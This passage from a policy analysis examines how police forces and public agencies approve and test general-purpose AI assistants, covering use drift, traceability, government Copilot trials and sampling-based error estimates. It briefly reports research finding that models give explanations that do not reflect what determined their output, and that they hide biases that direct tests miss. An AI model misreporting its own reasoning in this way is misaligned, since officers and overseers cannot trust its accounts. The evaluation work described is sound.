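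Bias is also harder to find, because there is no error rate to compare between groups. An assistant might describe one man as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" when both behaved the same way, and a supervisor would notice only by comparing many reports. Asking the model directly may not help. Relins and Birks cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed standard bias tests still linked race with crime and weapons on indirect tests.

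An assistant will explain its answer if asked, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such explanations often did not reflect what had determined the output. An officer who reads a sensible reason for rating someone as high-risk therefore cannot tell whether that reason led to the rating.

Accountability suffers because an assistant can do the officer's own analytical work. A call handler who sees a flag adds information the tool lacks, such as what she heard in the background. An officer who receives a finished analysis of a case file has to redo it to find out whether it is wrong, which saves her no work. Relins and Birks consider human review "conceptually incoherent" for many such tasks, but this goes too far because checking is often quicker than writing. If a summary gives a page number for every date, an officer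 can verify ten dates in a few minutes. To find facts the summary left out, however, she has to read the file.

Relins and Birks also worry that fluent text is hard to resist. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The result may not carry over to an assistant that summarises burglaries, because the experiments concerned political persuasion and such an assistant is not tuned to persuade.

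### Why the stakes depend on the setting

Governments usually respond to these problems by reserving the strictest checks for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks object that a tool's stakes vary with how people use its output. A summary of an incident report may be a small convenience until a supervisor reads it to decide whether a child is at risk. The prompt and the summary are the same in both cases, and the officer who wrote the prompt may not know that the supervisor will see the summary.

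They also argue that the risks of many low-stakes uses can add up. Imagine a police force in which 2,000 officers each use an assistant to write five summaries a week, and 1% of the summaries leave out something important. The force would add 100 faulty summaries to its records every week. Most would never matter, and an assessor would be right to call any one of them low-risk. But officers search those records for years afterwards and can't tell which summaries are faulty.

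Some effects do not show up in individual outputs. *Risk Regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Government* (Lamchek and Trieu, 2026) reports that Australia's Copilot trial relied on users to check facts, on tests of whether agencies were ready, and on contractual assurances from suppliers. The paper found that the trial largely ignored how the tool might change the way teams work or affect people's own abilities over time. An assessment of one use would probably miss both effects, because they depend on more than one use.

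Relins and Birks suggest treating all policing as a high-stakes domain to avoid arguments about thresholds. This would be simple, but it would give the minutes of a meeting about parking the same status as a summary of a rape case. A better response to their point would be to classify the places where an output might end up. A force could, for example, require strict checks on anything that enters a case file, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.

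### Five ways an approval can stop matching the work

#### Nobody can list the uses

An assessor needs a list of uses, but staff keep thinking of new ones. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), one of the more thorough attempts at a list for policing, identifies 15 tasks that language models could do, 17 risks and 42 examples of how those risks could affect a case. It describes its list as not exhaustive and leaves out productivity and general administration. Yet officers in England and Wales are most clearly encouraged to use Copilot for administrative work, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026).

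A force could find uses missing from its approved list by checking the list against a sample of prompts, if its privacy rules allow that. It could also ask staff what they do with the assistant and promise not to punish honest answers, since those with the most unusual uses would otherwise have the most reason to keep quiet.

#### A use drifts from low to high stakes

Suppose an analyst uses an AI assistant every Monday to summarise reports of antisocial behaviour for a residents' meeting. An inspector starts using the summary to decide where to send patrols, and a year later a colleague uses it to decide which reports to close. The analyst has not changed her prompt, so the assistant's logs would show nothing unusual.

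To notice this drift, the force has to work backwards from its decisions. A reviewer could take 20 closed reports and ask what the officer had read before closing each one. If the answer is often the Monday summary, the summary needs a new assessment.

Some users deliberately move a tool to higher-stakes work. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation over allegations of telling a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. No charges had been brought by late August. A better list of approved uses would do little to stop someone who intends to mislead prosecutors, though good records might help catch them.

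#### The output reaches someone who does not know its origin

An officer who pastes an AI summary into a case file knows where it came from, but the prosecutor who opens the file may take it for the officer's own account. Police Professional lists questions a defence lawyer could ask, including what information the AI received, what it added or removed, and whether anyone checked each claim against the evidence. Six months later, the officer may not remember the answers. In much the same way, a match that Copilot had invented got into West Midlands Police's case for banning visiting football supporters.

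Even light editing with AI can cause problems. In *Godwin v Godwin*, an English civil case, the defendant and his former wife said they had written their own witness statements and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. According to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, the High Court still questioned whether the statements were in their own words, partly because the original drafts were missing.

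*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that public bodies write traceability into their contracts. For example, a case-handling system would have to log the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision. This works inside one system, but the log does not track text that someone copies into an email. The agency also needs a rule that staff keep the original and label the AI version. An auditor can check whether staff follow the rule by picking a paragraph from a file and trying to find its source.

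#### The model or its features change after approval

New functions can undermine an approval as much as a replacement model can. If an assistant that could only write gains the ability to send messages or update records, its mistakes can take effect before anyone corrects them. For example, a letter sent to the wrong address could reveal to a violent man where his former partner lives.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that let AI systems take actions, found that general-purpose tools accounted for a growing share of use. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and clear risks, but one that operates a web browser can download either a necessary file or malware. An agency that approves "web browsing" has therefore approved another function with no fixed list of uses.

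Derbyshire County Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) went through seven versions in less than 22 months. In November 2024 the council added a reference to AI agents, and six days later it restricted staff to Copilot and ruled out decisions made by AI. The council was paying attention, but revising a policy does not involve retesting any of the uses that staff had under the old version.

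An agency can notice some changes in the tool by running the same 50 typical requests, with known good answers, every month. It also needs someone to read the supplier's notices and check which new features are already on. Abbasi and colleagues recommend an approval process for model updates, but this would help only if the supplier agreed to hold each update until the agency had decided.

#### Each organisation assumes that another one checked

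The supplier tests the model, a central buyer checks prices and security, the police force writes a policy, and the officer has to check the output. Each could believe that someone else had tested whether the assistant summarises incident logs well.

British policing has several such divisions. Copilot is available to forces through a national Microsoft agreement, but until now individual chief officers have led most police AI work from their own budgets, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a government factsheet. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* covers data management and cyber security for tools such as Copilot, but excludes most legal questions and leaves other principles of use to a national document. The College of Policing tells officers that they remain accountable for whatever they produce with Copilot, and its training course takes about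 ten minutes. Much of the responsibility therefore rests with constables who cannot test the model or find out which version they are using.

A force could look for gaps before anything goes wrong. It could invent an error, such as a summary that omits a suicide threat, and ask each organisation to show which of its checks would catch it.

### One approval and four tasks

Suppose a police force approves an assistant for "drafting and summarising". The assessor confirms where the supplier stores data, completes a DPIA for internal documents, and compares 40 summaries of meetings and reports with the originals. She finds few errors and tells staff to check what the assistant writes. Her assessment is sensible for the work she has in mind.

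A neighbourhood team uses the assistant for its meeting notes. The assessment covers this use almost completely, since the assessor tested the same kind of material and the people who read the notes were at the meeting. If the assistant assigns an action to the wrong sergeant, he will probably complain.

A constable then pastes in his rough notes of a conversation with a shop worker and asks for a witness statement. He thinks the approval covers this because it is drafting. The checks on where the data goes are still partly useful, though the DPIA did not cover witnesses. Nobody has tested whether the assistant changes evidence. Calder and colleagues write that added content might make weak evidence look strong enough for a charge, or that the defence might find the addition and use it to discredit a truthful witness. Either could happen if the shop worker said the man "had something in his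 hand" and the assistant wrote that he "held an object as a weapon". In England and Wales, the College's training now forbids this use without specific approval.

Next, an administrator pastes in 60 complaints from the public and asks for a short summary of each, with the most urgent first. The assessor tested summaries but not ranking, so her results offer some evidence about the first half of the request and none about the second. A complaint that says "my wrist still hurts" in broken English may be ranked below three angry pages about a parking ticket. The administrator starts at the top, so it could be weeks before anyone reads the complaint about the wrist. To test this use, the force would need complaints that experienced staff had already ranked, and would have to compare the results for different groups of people.

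Finally, a sergeant asks for a half-page safety briefing before two officers visit a house. The assistant summarises five years of incident logs and leaves out a line about a knife. The assessment covered summarising long reports, but only for readers with time to check the summaries. These officers will be at the door in 20 minutes and don't know that the sergeant used AI. Some of the logs might themselves be AI summaries by then, in which case the line about the knife could have been lost before the sergeant asked for the briefing.

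The words "drafting and summarising" describe what the model does with text, and they fit all four requests reasonably well. An approval that specified the material, the readers and the permitted purpose would have been more useful. For example, approval for "notes of internal meetings, for people who attended" would cover the first task and exclude the others.

### Adaptive risk management

Xavier proposes that agencies keep adjusting their controls as evidence comes in, so that they would not have to choose between a one-off approval and a ban. He starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which a government may fix poor rules in place if it acts too early but may leave people exposed to harm if it waits for proof.

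Xavier's framework has six parts:

- monitoring what new models can do, including how long they can work without help
- sorting each use by the type of risk, the sector and how easily someone could reverse an error
- setting "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically
- combining several safeguards, such as access limits, logs and incident reports, so that no single one has to be perfect
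- planning how people's work, training and responsibilities will change
- reviewing incidents, near misses and model updates on a fixed cycle, such as every quarter

The police force in the example could agree on rules before a problem arises, when agreement is easier. It could decide that if reviewers find two serious omissions in one type of summary in a month, every summary of that type will need a second reader. It could also decide that if the supplier adds a function that sends messages, the administrator will keep it off until someone has tested it.

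This approach handles changes to the product well, and it could catch a use that had drifted at the next quarterly review. It helps less with the missing list, because an agency has to know about a use before it can put it in a tier. The triggers also depend on someone reporting incidents. If nobody notices that the line about the knife is missing, no trigger fires. Xavier's framework would be a clear improvement on approving an assistant once, but an agency would still need some initial evidence of how well the assistant does each important task.

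### Measuring the frequent uses

That evidence may be easier to get than Relins and Birks suggest. They write that there is no established method for building such evidence for general-purpose AI. But in a second paper, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), they tested whether a language model could find signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force.

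The researchers divided the logs into 3,850 segments and ran the model five times on each segment for each of the four problems. Changes in its answers between runs showed where its results were uncertain. People reviewed 250 segments, and the researchers used their corrections to adjust the totals.

When the model found no sign of a problem, the reviewers agreed at least 96% of the time. It did worse when it thought it had found something. It gave 34 of the reviewed segments a label of strong evidence for substance misuse, and the reviewers accepted only 16 of those labels. It sometimes treated a stay in a hotel or hospital as a sign of homelessness. The adjusted totals were all lower than the model's own:

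| Problem | Incidents with any evidence, according to the model | After correction | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

Relins and Birks conclude that the method can estimate how common these problems are across a force, but that it makes errors about individuals too often and too unpredictably for many operational decisions. The study supports their broader argument in that the measurement took a lot of human work. But it also weakens the claim that nobody has a method, because once they had defined the task and the labels, they could measure a general-purpose model much as they would a narrow tool.

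A label is easier to mark than a summary, but evaluators have also tested longer documents. Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird studied an AI application in Hertfordshire that turns video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements and other documents. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the application's statements were less readable than the average officer's and contained some hallucinations. Calder and colleagues note that the evaluators did not compare AI and human reports of the same interviews, which weakens the comparison.

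An agency can do something similar for any frequent use if it decides what would make an output unacceptable. Suppose a team produces 2,000 complaint summaries a month, and a reviewer compares a random 300 with the originals. She finds 12 that omit a serious fact, or 4%. The true rate is probably between 2% and 7%, or 40 to 140 bad summaries a month. Even if she had found none, the true rate could be about 1%. The review takes 75 hours at 15 minutes per summary.

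*Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving more weight to errors that could do more harm. Its advice comes from a workshop that researchers, police chiefs and the Home Office held in November 2025. One participant noted that a transcript with 80% accuracy might lack only some ums and ahs, while the errors in one with 95% accuracy could turn an innocent remark into a confession. The paper also suggests testing on less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting, before moving on to sexual offences, and continuing to test after deployment.

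Sampling does not work for rare uses. A sergeant who asks for a safety briefing three times a year will never have 300 of them to sample. The force could group similar requests, but it would first have to find them. A group that mixes briefings with meeting notes could also have a good average and still contain the most dangerous errors. Sampling could therefore cover most of what an assistant writes but miss some of the uses that most need checking.

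### Which claims rest on older models

Much of the technical evidence that Relins and Birks cite dates from 2022 to 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In their study of incident logs, they used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an older and fairly small model. The data was too sensitive to send to an outside service, and their secure computer could not run a larger model. A current model would very likely make fewer of the same mistakes.

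| Claim | Basis | Could a better model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations may not show how a model reached its answer | Turpin and colleagues (2023), and later work | Possibly; someone has to test current models |
| Models can pass direct bias tests and still have hidden biases | Bai and colleagues (2025) | Possibly; this also needs new tests |
| More persuasive models are less accurate | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), on politics | Possibly, and it may never have applied to summaries |
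| Models see signs of vulnerability that are not there | Relins and Birks, with Llama 3 | Very likely |
| Each new use requires only a prompt | How the products work | No; staff will probably try more uses |
| The stakes depend on who relies on the output | How organisations work | No |
| To find an omission, a reviewer has to consult the source | The nature of a summary | No, though omissions may become rarer |

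The case against approving an assistant once for all uses depends mainly on the claims about how organisations work, which hold up best. The claim that current assistants are too unreliable for police work needs evidence from current assistants.

Better general performance does not show on its own that a tool will work well for a particular service. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to guide business owners through local bureaucracy, to illustrate the risk of relying on general performance without local testing. A newer model may well answer more legal questions correctly than its predecessor and still misinterpret one police force's abbreviations.

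### What it costs to withhold a tool

If a force refuses a useful assistant, its officers go on doing the work by hand, and they make mistakes too. In the study of incident logs, control room staff had not flagged mental ill health in 220 incidents where the model found strong evidence of it, and had flagged it in 121 where the model found none. Relins and Birks caution that the staff may have had information from other systems, so these may not all have been errors. But when the researchers read some of the unflagged logs, they found explicit references to suicidal thoughts and named mental health conditions. A tool that finds those logs could help people even if someone has to check every result.

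Saving time also matters. Supporters of PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, say its tools could free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers for frontline work, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). This is a forecast, and time spent checking the output would reduce the gain, but saving even ten minutes per case file could be worthwhile across thousands of files.

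### The four recommendations

Relins and Birks want official guidance to distinguish narrow tools from general-purpose ones and say which rules apply to each. This would take little effort and would stop agencies from relying on an error rate that nobody has measured. They would also treat a whole system as general-purpose if any step in it uses a general-purpose model. But as suppliers add language models to most office software, nearly every tool could count as general-purpose, and agencies would then need another way to tell tested uses from untested ones.

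They also recommend a narrow tool wherever one would work and the force has the data and expertise to build it. A force that chooses a general-purpose model should record why. The advice makes sense for a large, stable task such as matching number plates, where a narrow tool has a known error rate. It is less useful for reading and writing. Relins and Birks used a language model for the incident logs because older methods were not flexible enough, and no force will build a separate tool for each kind of memo.

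Their most controversial proposal is to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have the methods and findings to show how it behaves in specific police tasks. They argue that the evidence has to come first because a force struggles to withdraw a tool once staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings. They do not say how operational use differs from administrative work, but their doubts about low-stakes uses suggest that they would define operational use broadly.

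Police forces in England and Wales have adopted a much narrower pause. In June 2026 they had to stop using AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Meanwhile, PoliceAI planned to open a Copilot Centre of Excellence in the autumn to share prompts and good practice. PoliceAI is also developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

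The narrower pause seems easier to justify because it covers work where an error could send someone to prison, but still lets forces use an assistant for meeting notes. Summaries do move from one kind of work to the other, as Relins and Birks could reply, but a strict rule about what may enter a case file would address this more directly than a ban on taking notes.

A complete pause would also make some evidence harder to collect, because Ogbonna and colleagues want to test the tools in live police work. A force could collect some of that evidence by running an assistant in the background. Officers would prepare their cases as usual, without relying on the AI, and evaluators would later compare the assistant's version with theirs. The force would learn how often the assistant was wrong, but not how officers behave when they can see its answer.

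Any pause needs enforcement. Police in Portland, Oregon, may not use AI, but Kaye (2026) reported in *Portland police are banned from using AI* that records show police and city staff met for months to prepare to use prohibited tools. Planning for a change in the rules does not break them, but this preparation would make the ban harder to keep.

Relins and Birks's last recommendation is for an independent regulator that would develop the evidence, decide which police uses may go ahead, publish its reasoning and suspend an approval when a model changes. PoliceAI is not that body. It grew out of the police chiefs' own AI work, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026), and the College of Policing hosts it. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) reports that it has £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools in every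 force. Katz (2026), a government minister, promised in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that police tools would be "rigorously tested before operational use". That is close to what Relins and Birks want, except that the organisation testing the tools would also have to roll them out.

A separate regulator could manage a limited list of tasks. If it retested the 15 tasks that Calder and colleagues identified after each of four model updates a year, it would need to run 60 evaluations. If each evaluation took a team one month, the regulator would need five teams. For 200 tasks it would need 67 teams, so it would have to group similar tasks or leave the forces to evaluate most of them.

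## Testing the assistant and the people who check its output

An agency that has to evaluate an AI assistant itself can learn from the trials governments have run since 2024, including from what they left out. The largest trials asked staff how much time they thought they had saved, but did not compare a large sample of outputs with the source documents or measure how many errors staff caught before passing the work on.

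### What the 2024 trials measured

Australia tested Copilot from January to June 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 56 agencies handed out about 5,765 licences, fewer than the 7,500 participants in Parliament's account. The evaluators surveyed staff before, during and after the trial, receiving 1,556, 1,159 and 831 replies, and also ran interviews and focus groups. 69% of the people surveyed agreed that Copilot made them faster, and 61% that it improved their work. They estimated that it saved them around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches. Up to 7% said that Copilot added time to some activities, and staff spent part of the time they saved checking and editing what it wrote.

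The survey had a 5% margin of error, which accounts only for chance differences in who replied. Participants were mostly volunteers, and 73% were optimistic about Copilot before the trial began, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*. Service delivery staff make up about a quarter of Australia's public service but gave only around 5% of the survey responses. The results are therefore weak evidence about these staff, whose mistakes affect the public most directly.

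The UK's trial ran from 30 September to the end of December 2024, with 20,000 licences in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on a survey that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the trial. Each user chose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and nobody timed any work. To calculate the average, the analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The result depends heavily on the 12,885 people who did not reply. If they had saved nothing, the average would be about nine minutes, though that is surely too low, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least monthly.

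The Department for Work and Pensions went further by also surveying staff without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusted for differences in grade, job and keenness on AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes this estimate more convincing than the 26-minute one, but it still relies on self-reports. The department had no measurements from before the trial, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and excluded frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres.

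Users outside these trials are just as positive. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. About 80% of those who used generative AI said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what their employer expected of them. If the gains were large and visible, one might expect more managers to have raised their expectations, but managers may not know about them. In Australia's trial, 61% of those surveyed could not confidently identify work that Copilot had produced.

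### Reported savings and observed work

One of the smaller trials produced the most useful early evaluation. The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff in late 2024, choosing about 30% of them at random. For the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of the staff kept a diary for a week. They recorded 1,424 tasks, how long each took, and their guess at how long it would have taken without Copilot.

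The analysts then made a correction that was missing from the larger trials. They counted the time as lost if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours each time staff generated images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, while the saving on drafting documents hardly changed, at 1.3 hours.

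The evaluators also watched 11 people do short fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the finished work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
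| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

Only two or three people did each task in each group, so one unusually good or bad participant could have produced any of these differences. The department warned readers to treat them with caution, and they don't show how well Copilot handles Excel today. But the design is worth copying because it measured both speed and accuracy on the same task, and the PowerPoint slides would have counted as a success if it had measured only time.

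The two methods can give very different results for email. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to save 25 minutes a day on email. In the observed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade, people with Copilot finished their email 13 seconds sooner. At that rate, they would have to write about 115 emails a day to save 25 minutes. Real emails may be harder than the test email, and Copilot may help more with harder ones. Even so, an agency that wants to justify a purchase with time savings should time some of the work.

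The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. However, measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the evaluators collected little data on it.

### Trials with newer models

The 2024 trials are now outdated as evidence about accuracy. Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot after Australia's trial began, according to the Digital Transformation Agency, and language models have improved greatly since then.

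Australia is now testing GovAI Chat, a government-run app that gives staff commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*. The first trial, in April 2026, was open to up to 5,000 people, and GovAI planned to start a second, with newer models, on 27 July. An entry in a policy database run by the OECD lists some of the planned measures, including time saved, satisfaction, confidence, how many users return and whether they would recommend the app. These would mostly show whether staff like the tool, though the entry also mentions other criteria without naming them, which may include accuracy.

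The UK has published better evidence about a different kind of tool, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the public using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, because of both the team's own engineering and better models. The team scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand in the first pilot, and reviewed answers to another 1,338 questions in the second. Its assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many answers failed because they covered only part of the question.

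Canada has tested a similar service called AI Answers. Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. People asked 3,222 questions in the last trial, so if the score applies to all of them, the service answered about 106 incorrectly.

These scores don't show that the Canadian service is better than the British one, since people asked them different questions and the assessors may have been stricter in one country. A housing department can also learn little from them about its own assistant, because both services answer questions from published guidance, while a summary of a complaint depends on what one tenant wrote. The department can still score its assistant's output against a written standard, and score it again after each change, as these teams do.

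### Choosing uses and cases

An agency can start by listing its most common uses of the assistant. Logs may show which application people used and how often, and interviews or diaries can show what they were doing. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, notes or summaries of meetings, emails, and summaries of written messages together made up 39% of all recorded tasks. Esnaashari and colleagues found a similar pattern, with emails the most common use and work involving direct contact with the public among the least common.

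Logs from the official assistant will not show how staff use other AI tools, so interviewers should ask about those too. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. A list of uses based only on frequency would leave out rare ones that could do a lot of harm, so the agency should add any that come up in interviews.

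Testers need real cases for each use. To test complaint summaries, for example, a council could draw 300 complaints at random from the past three months, after checking that its data protection impact assessment covers the test. It should use prompts that staff have typed, because a specialist's carefully written prompt would probably give better summaries than a busy housing officer's.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it may include very few of the hardest cases. The council could add a separate set of 50 difficult complaints, such as those that are long, badly scanned or written by people with limited English. It should report those results separately, because including them in the main sample would overstate the assistant's error rate in ordinary work.

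### Marking the outputs

The team should write down what counts as a serious error before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people who want the tool may decide, once they see an omission, that it did not matter much. For a complaint summary, a serious error could be any of these:

- leaving out a danger to someone's health or safety
- leaving out a deadline or a request for a particular remedy
- adding a fact that is not in the complaint
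- attributing something to the wrong person

Clumsy wording would be a minor error. Uses with different consequences need different lists of serious and minor errors. In meeting notes, for example, a serious error might be recording a decision that the attendees never made.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) offers a useful starting point. It describes scoring the service on six criteria: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include the necessary details, stay consistent, and avoid the risk of embarrassing the government. Consistency is easy to forget because a single test of each case cannot measure it.

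Experts in the service should mark the summaries with the original complaint in front of them, without knowing which ones came from the assistant. The council can arrange this by mixing in summaries that staff wrote by hand and removing names and telltale formatting. Marking the staff summaries also gives the council an error rate for human work, which it needs to tell whether the assistant makes things better or worse.

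Two experts should separately mark the same sample of outputs. If they disagree about 15 out of 60, the definition of a serious error is probably too vague, and the council should clarify it before marking the rest.

Software can help check large volumes of output. The GOV.UK Chat team uses language models to score answers, alongside expert review and continuous monitoring of live conversations. A council could have a model flag suspicious summaries for experts to read. But that model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the summaries, so the experts should also read a random sample of those it did not flag.

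### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the experts read 300 summaries and find no serious errors. If the assistant's true error rate were 1%, each summary would have a 99% chance of being free of serious errors, and the chance that all 300 were would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The council can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of outputs in a sample with no serious errors gives this limit quickly.

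Even a low error rate can produce many errors in a large agency. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade's trial used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day. At that rate, a department with 44,000 users, fewer than HMRC plans to license, would produce about 50,000 outputs a day. At a 1% error rate, about 500 of those would contain a serious error.

| Outputs marked, with no serious error | Highest likely error rate (95% confidence) | Errors a day in 50,000 outputs | Marking time at 15 minutes each |
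|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Up to 2,900 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | Up to 1,500 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 500 | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 150 | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 50 | 750 hours |

These are upper limits, so the true number could be much lower, even zero. They also apply only to the kind of work in the sample. If a council marked 15 outputs from each of 20 uses and found no errors, it would have a clean sample of 300 for the assistant as a whole, but the true error rate for any one use, such as complaint summaries, could still be as high as 18%. To get the 1% limit for each of the 20 uses, its experts would have to mark 6,000 outputs.

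Marking 6,000 outputs would take 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one person. If the Department for Work and Pensions is right that its 3,549 users each saved 19 minutes a day, together they saved over 1,100 hours every working day, and the marking would use less than a day and a half of those savings. An agency that believes its own figures on time savings therefore has little reason to say it lacks the time for the test.

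An agency does not need to test every use equally. Testing 50 outputs may be enough for notes of routine meetings, since the people who attended can correct mistakes. Even 300 may be too few for summaries used in decisions about people's homes or income.

### Repeated runs and new versions

An assistant can give two different answers to the same request, so a case that goes well once may go badly the next time. Suppose the testers run 100 complaints through it five times each, and 5% of the 500 summaries have a serious error. The assistant might fail every time on the same five complaints and never on the others. Or it might have a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the complaint, in which case about 23 of the 100 complaints would have at least one bad summary.

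In the first situation, the council should look for what the five complaints have in common. If they all came with photographs, for example, it can tell staff not to use the assistant for complaints with photographs. In the second, the council has no such group to exclude, but it could find some of the errors by running the assistant twice on each complaint and comparing the summaries. The average error rate is the same in both situations, and testers who ran each complaint only once could not tell them apart.

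Running the same cases repeatedly is no substitute for testing more cases. If the council ran 60 complaints five times each, it would have 300 summaries but would have tested the tool on only 60 complaints, so the 1% limit would not apply.

Changing the model can make earlier test results invalid. A newer model will often be better overall, as the rise from 76% to 90% for GOV.UK Chat suggests, but it can still do worse at a particular task. With each change, the Government Digital Service tries to improve at least one of its six criteria without making any of the others worse. Because it runs the service itself, it can hold back a change that fails this test, whereas an agency using Copilot may get the new version before it has finished testing.

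The agency can at least run the same cases through the old and new versions and read those where the results differ. Suppose each version makes a serious error in six of 300 summaries. Little has changed if they are the same six, but if they are different, staff who had learned when to distrust the old version will look for errors in the wrong places. Abbasi and colleagues recommend traceability that extends to model versions, which would let a tester find out which version wrote a faulty summary.

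Copilot had 60 updates during and after one trial, too many for an agency to repeat the full test each time. The agency could instead run a short test of 50 cases after any update that affects an important use, and repeat the full test only when the underlying model is replaced. Even if all 50 summaries were good, the true error rate could be almost 6%, so the short test can detect only a large drop in quality.

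### How well people check

Most agencies rely on human reviewers to catch any remaining errors, so an agency that tests only the assistant's output has tested only part of the system.

In the observed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade, the analyst marked the work that participants handed in. Participants could correct Copilot's work before submitting it, but their slides still scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy. The group was small, so this may not be typical, but it shows that people in a hurry can leave errors in a document that looks finished.

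The department's diaries are harder to interpret. When asked whether Copilot had ever given them false or misleading information as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no, and the rest didn't know, didn't answer or hadn't used it. Those who said no may not have received any false information, or may not have noticed it. Staff also said they spent less time checking 51% of emails and 48% of meeting notes than they would have without Copilot. The drafts may have had fewer mistakes, or staff may have trusted them too much. Some interviewees admitted they might not check an output thoroughly if they were not going to share it.

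Controlled experiments give some idea of why people accept poor drafts. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), AI reliably speeds up writing, but its effect on quality is mixed. In one study, skilled creative workers produced worse work when AI wrote most of the text as a "ghostwriter", because they stayed too close to its draft. They did not have this problem when they used it as a "sounding board" for feedback on their own writing. The study was about creative work, so the effect may differ in size for a caseworker checking facts.

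A better assistant could make reviewers worse at catching errors. If an assistant makes a serious error in 4% of summaries and staff catch half of them, 2% of summaries go out with a serious error. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate to 1%, but staff become so used to good summaries that they catch only one error in ten. Then 0.9% go out with a serious error, compared with 0.5% if staff had kept catching half. The new model is still an improvement, but the agency has lost more than a quarter of the gain it expected, and it could not detect that loss by testing the model alone.

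### When checking is cheaper than doing

Relins and Birks object that in police analysis, proper checking repeats the work the assistant was supposed to save. The same objection applies to many summaries. In the observed sessions, people without Copilot took about 42 minutes to read and summarise two reports, and people with it took about 13. If reading both reports takes 25 minutes, anyone who reads them in full to check Copilot's summary will save only about four minutes.

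The objection is right about omissions, but there are other errors that people can check much faster than they could do the work:

- A reader can follow a link to see whether a stated rule exists. GOV.UK Chat gives links for this purpose, and users said they appreciated them.
- An analyst can try a spreadsheet formula on five rows for which she already knows the answers.
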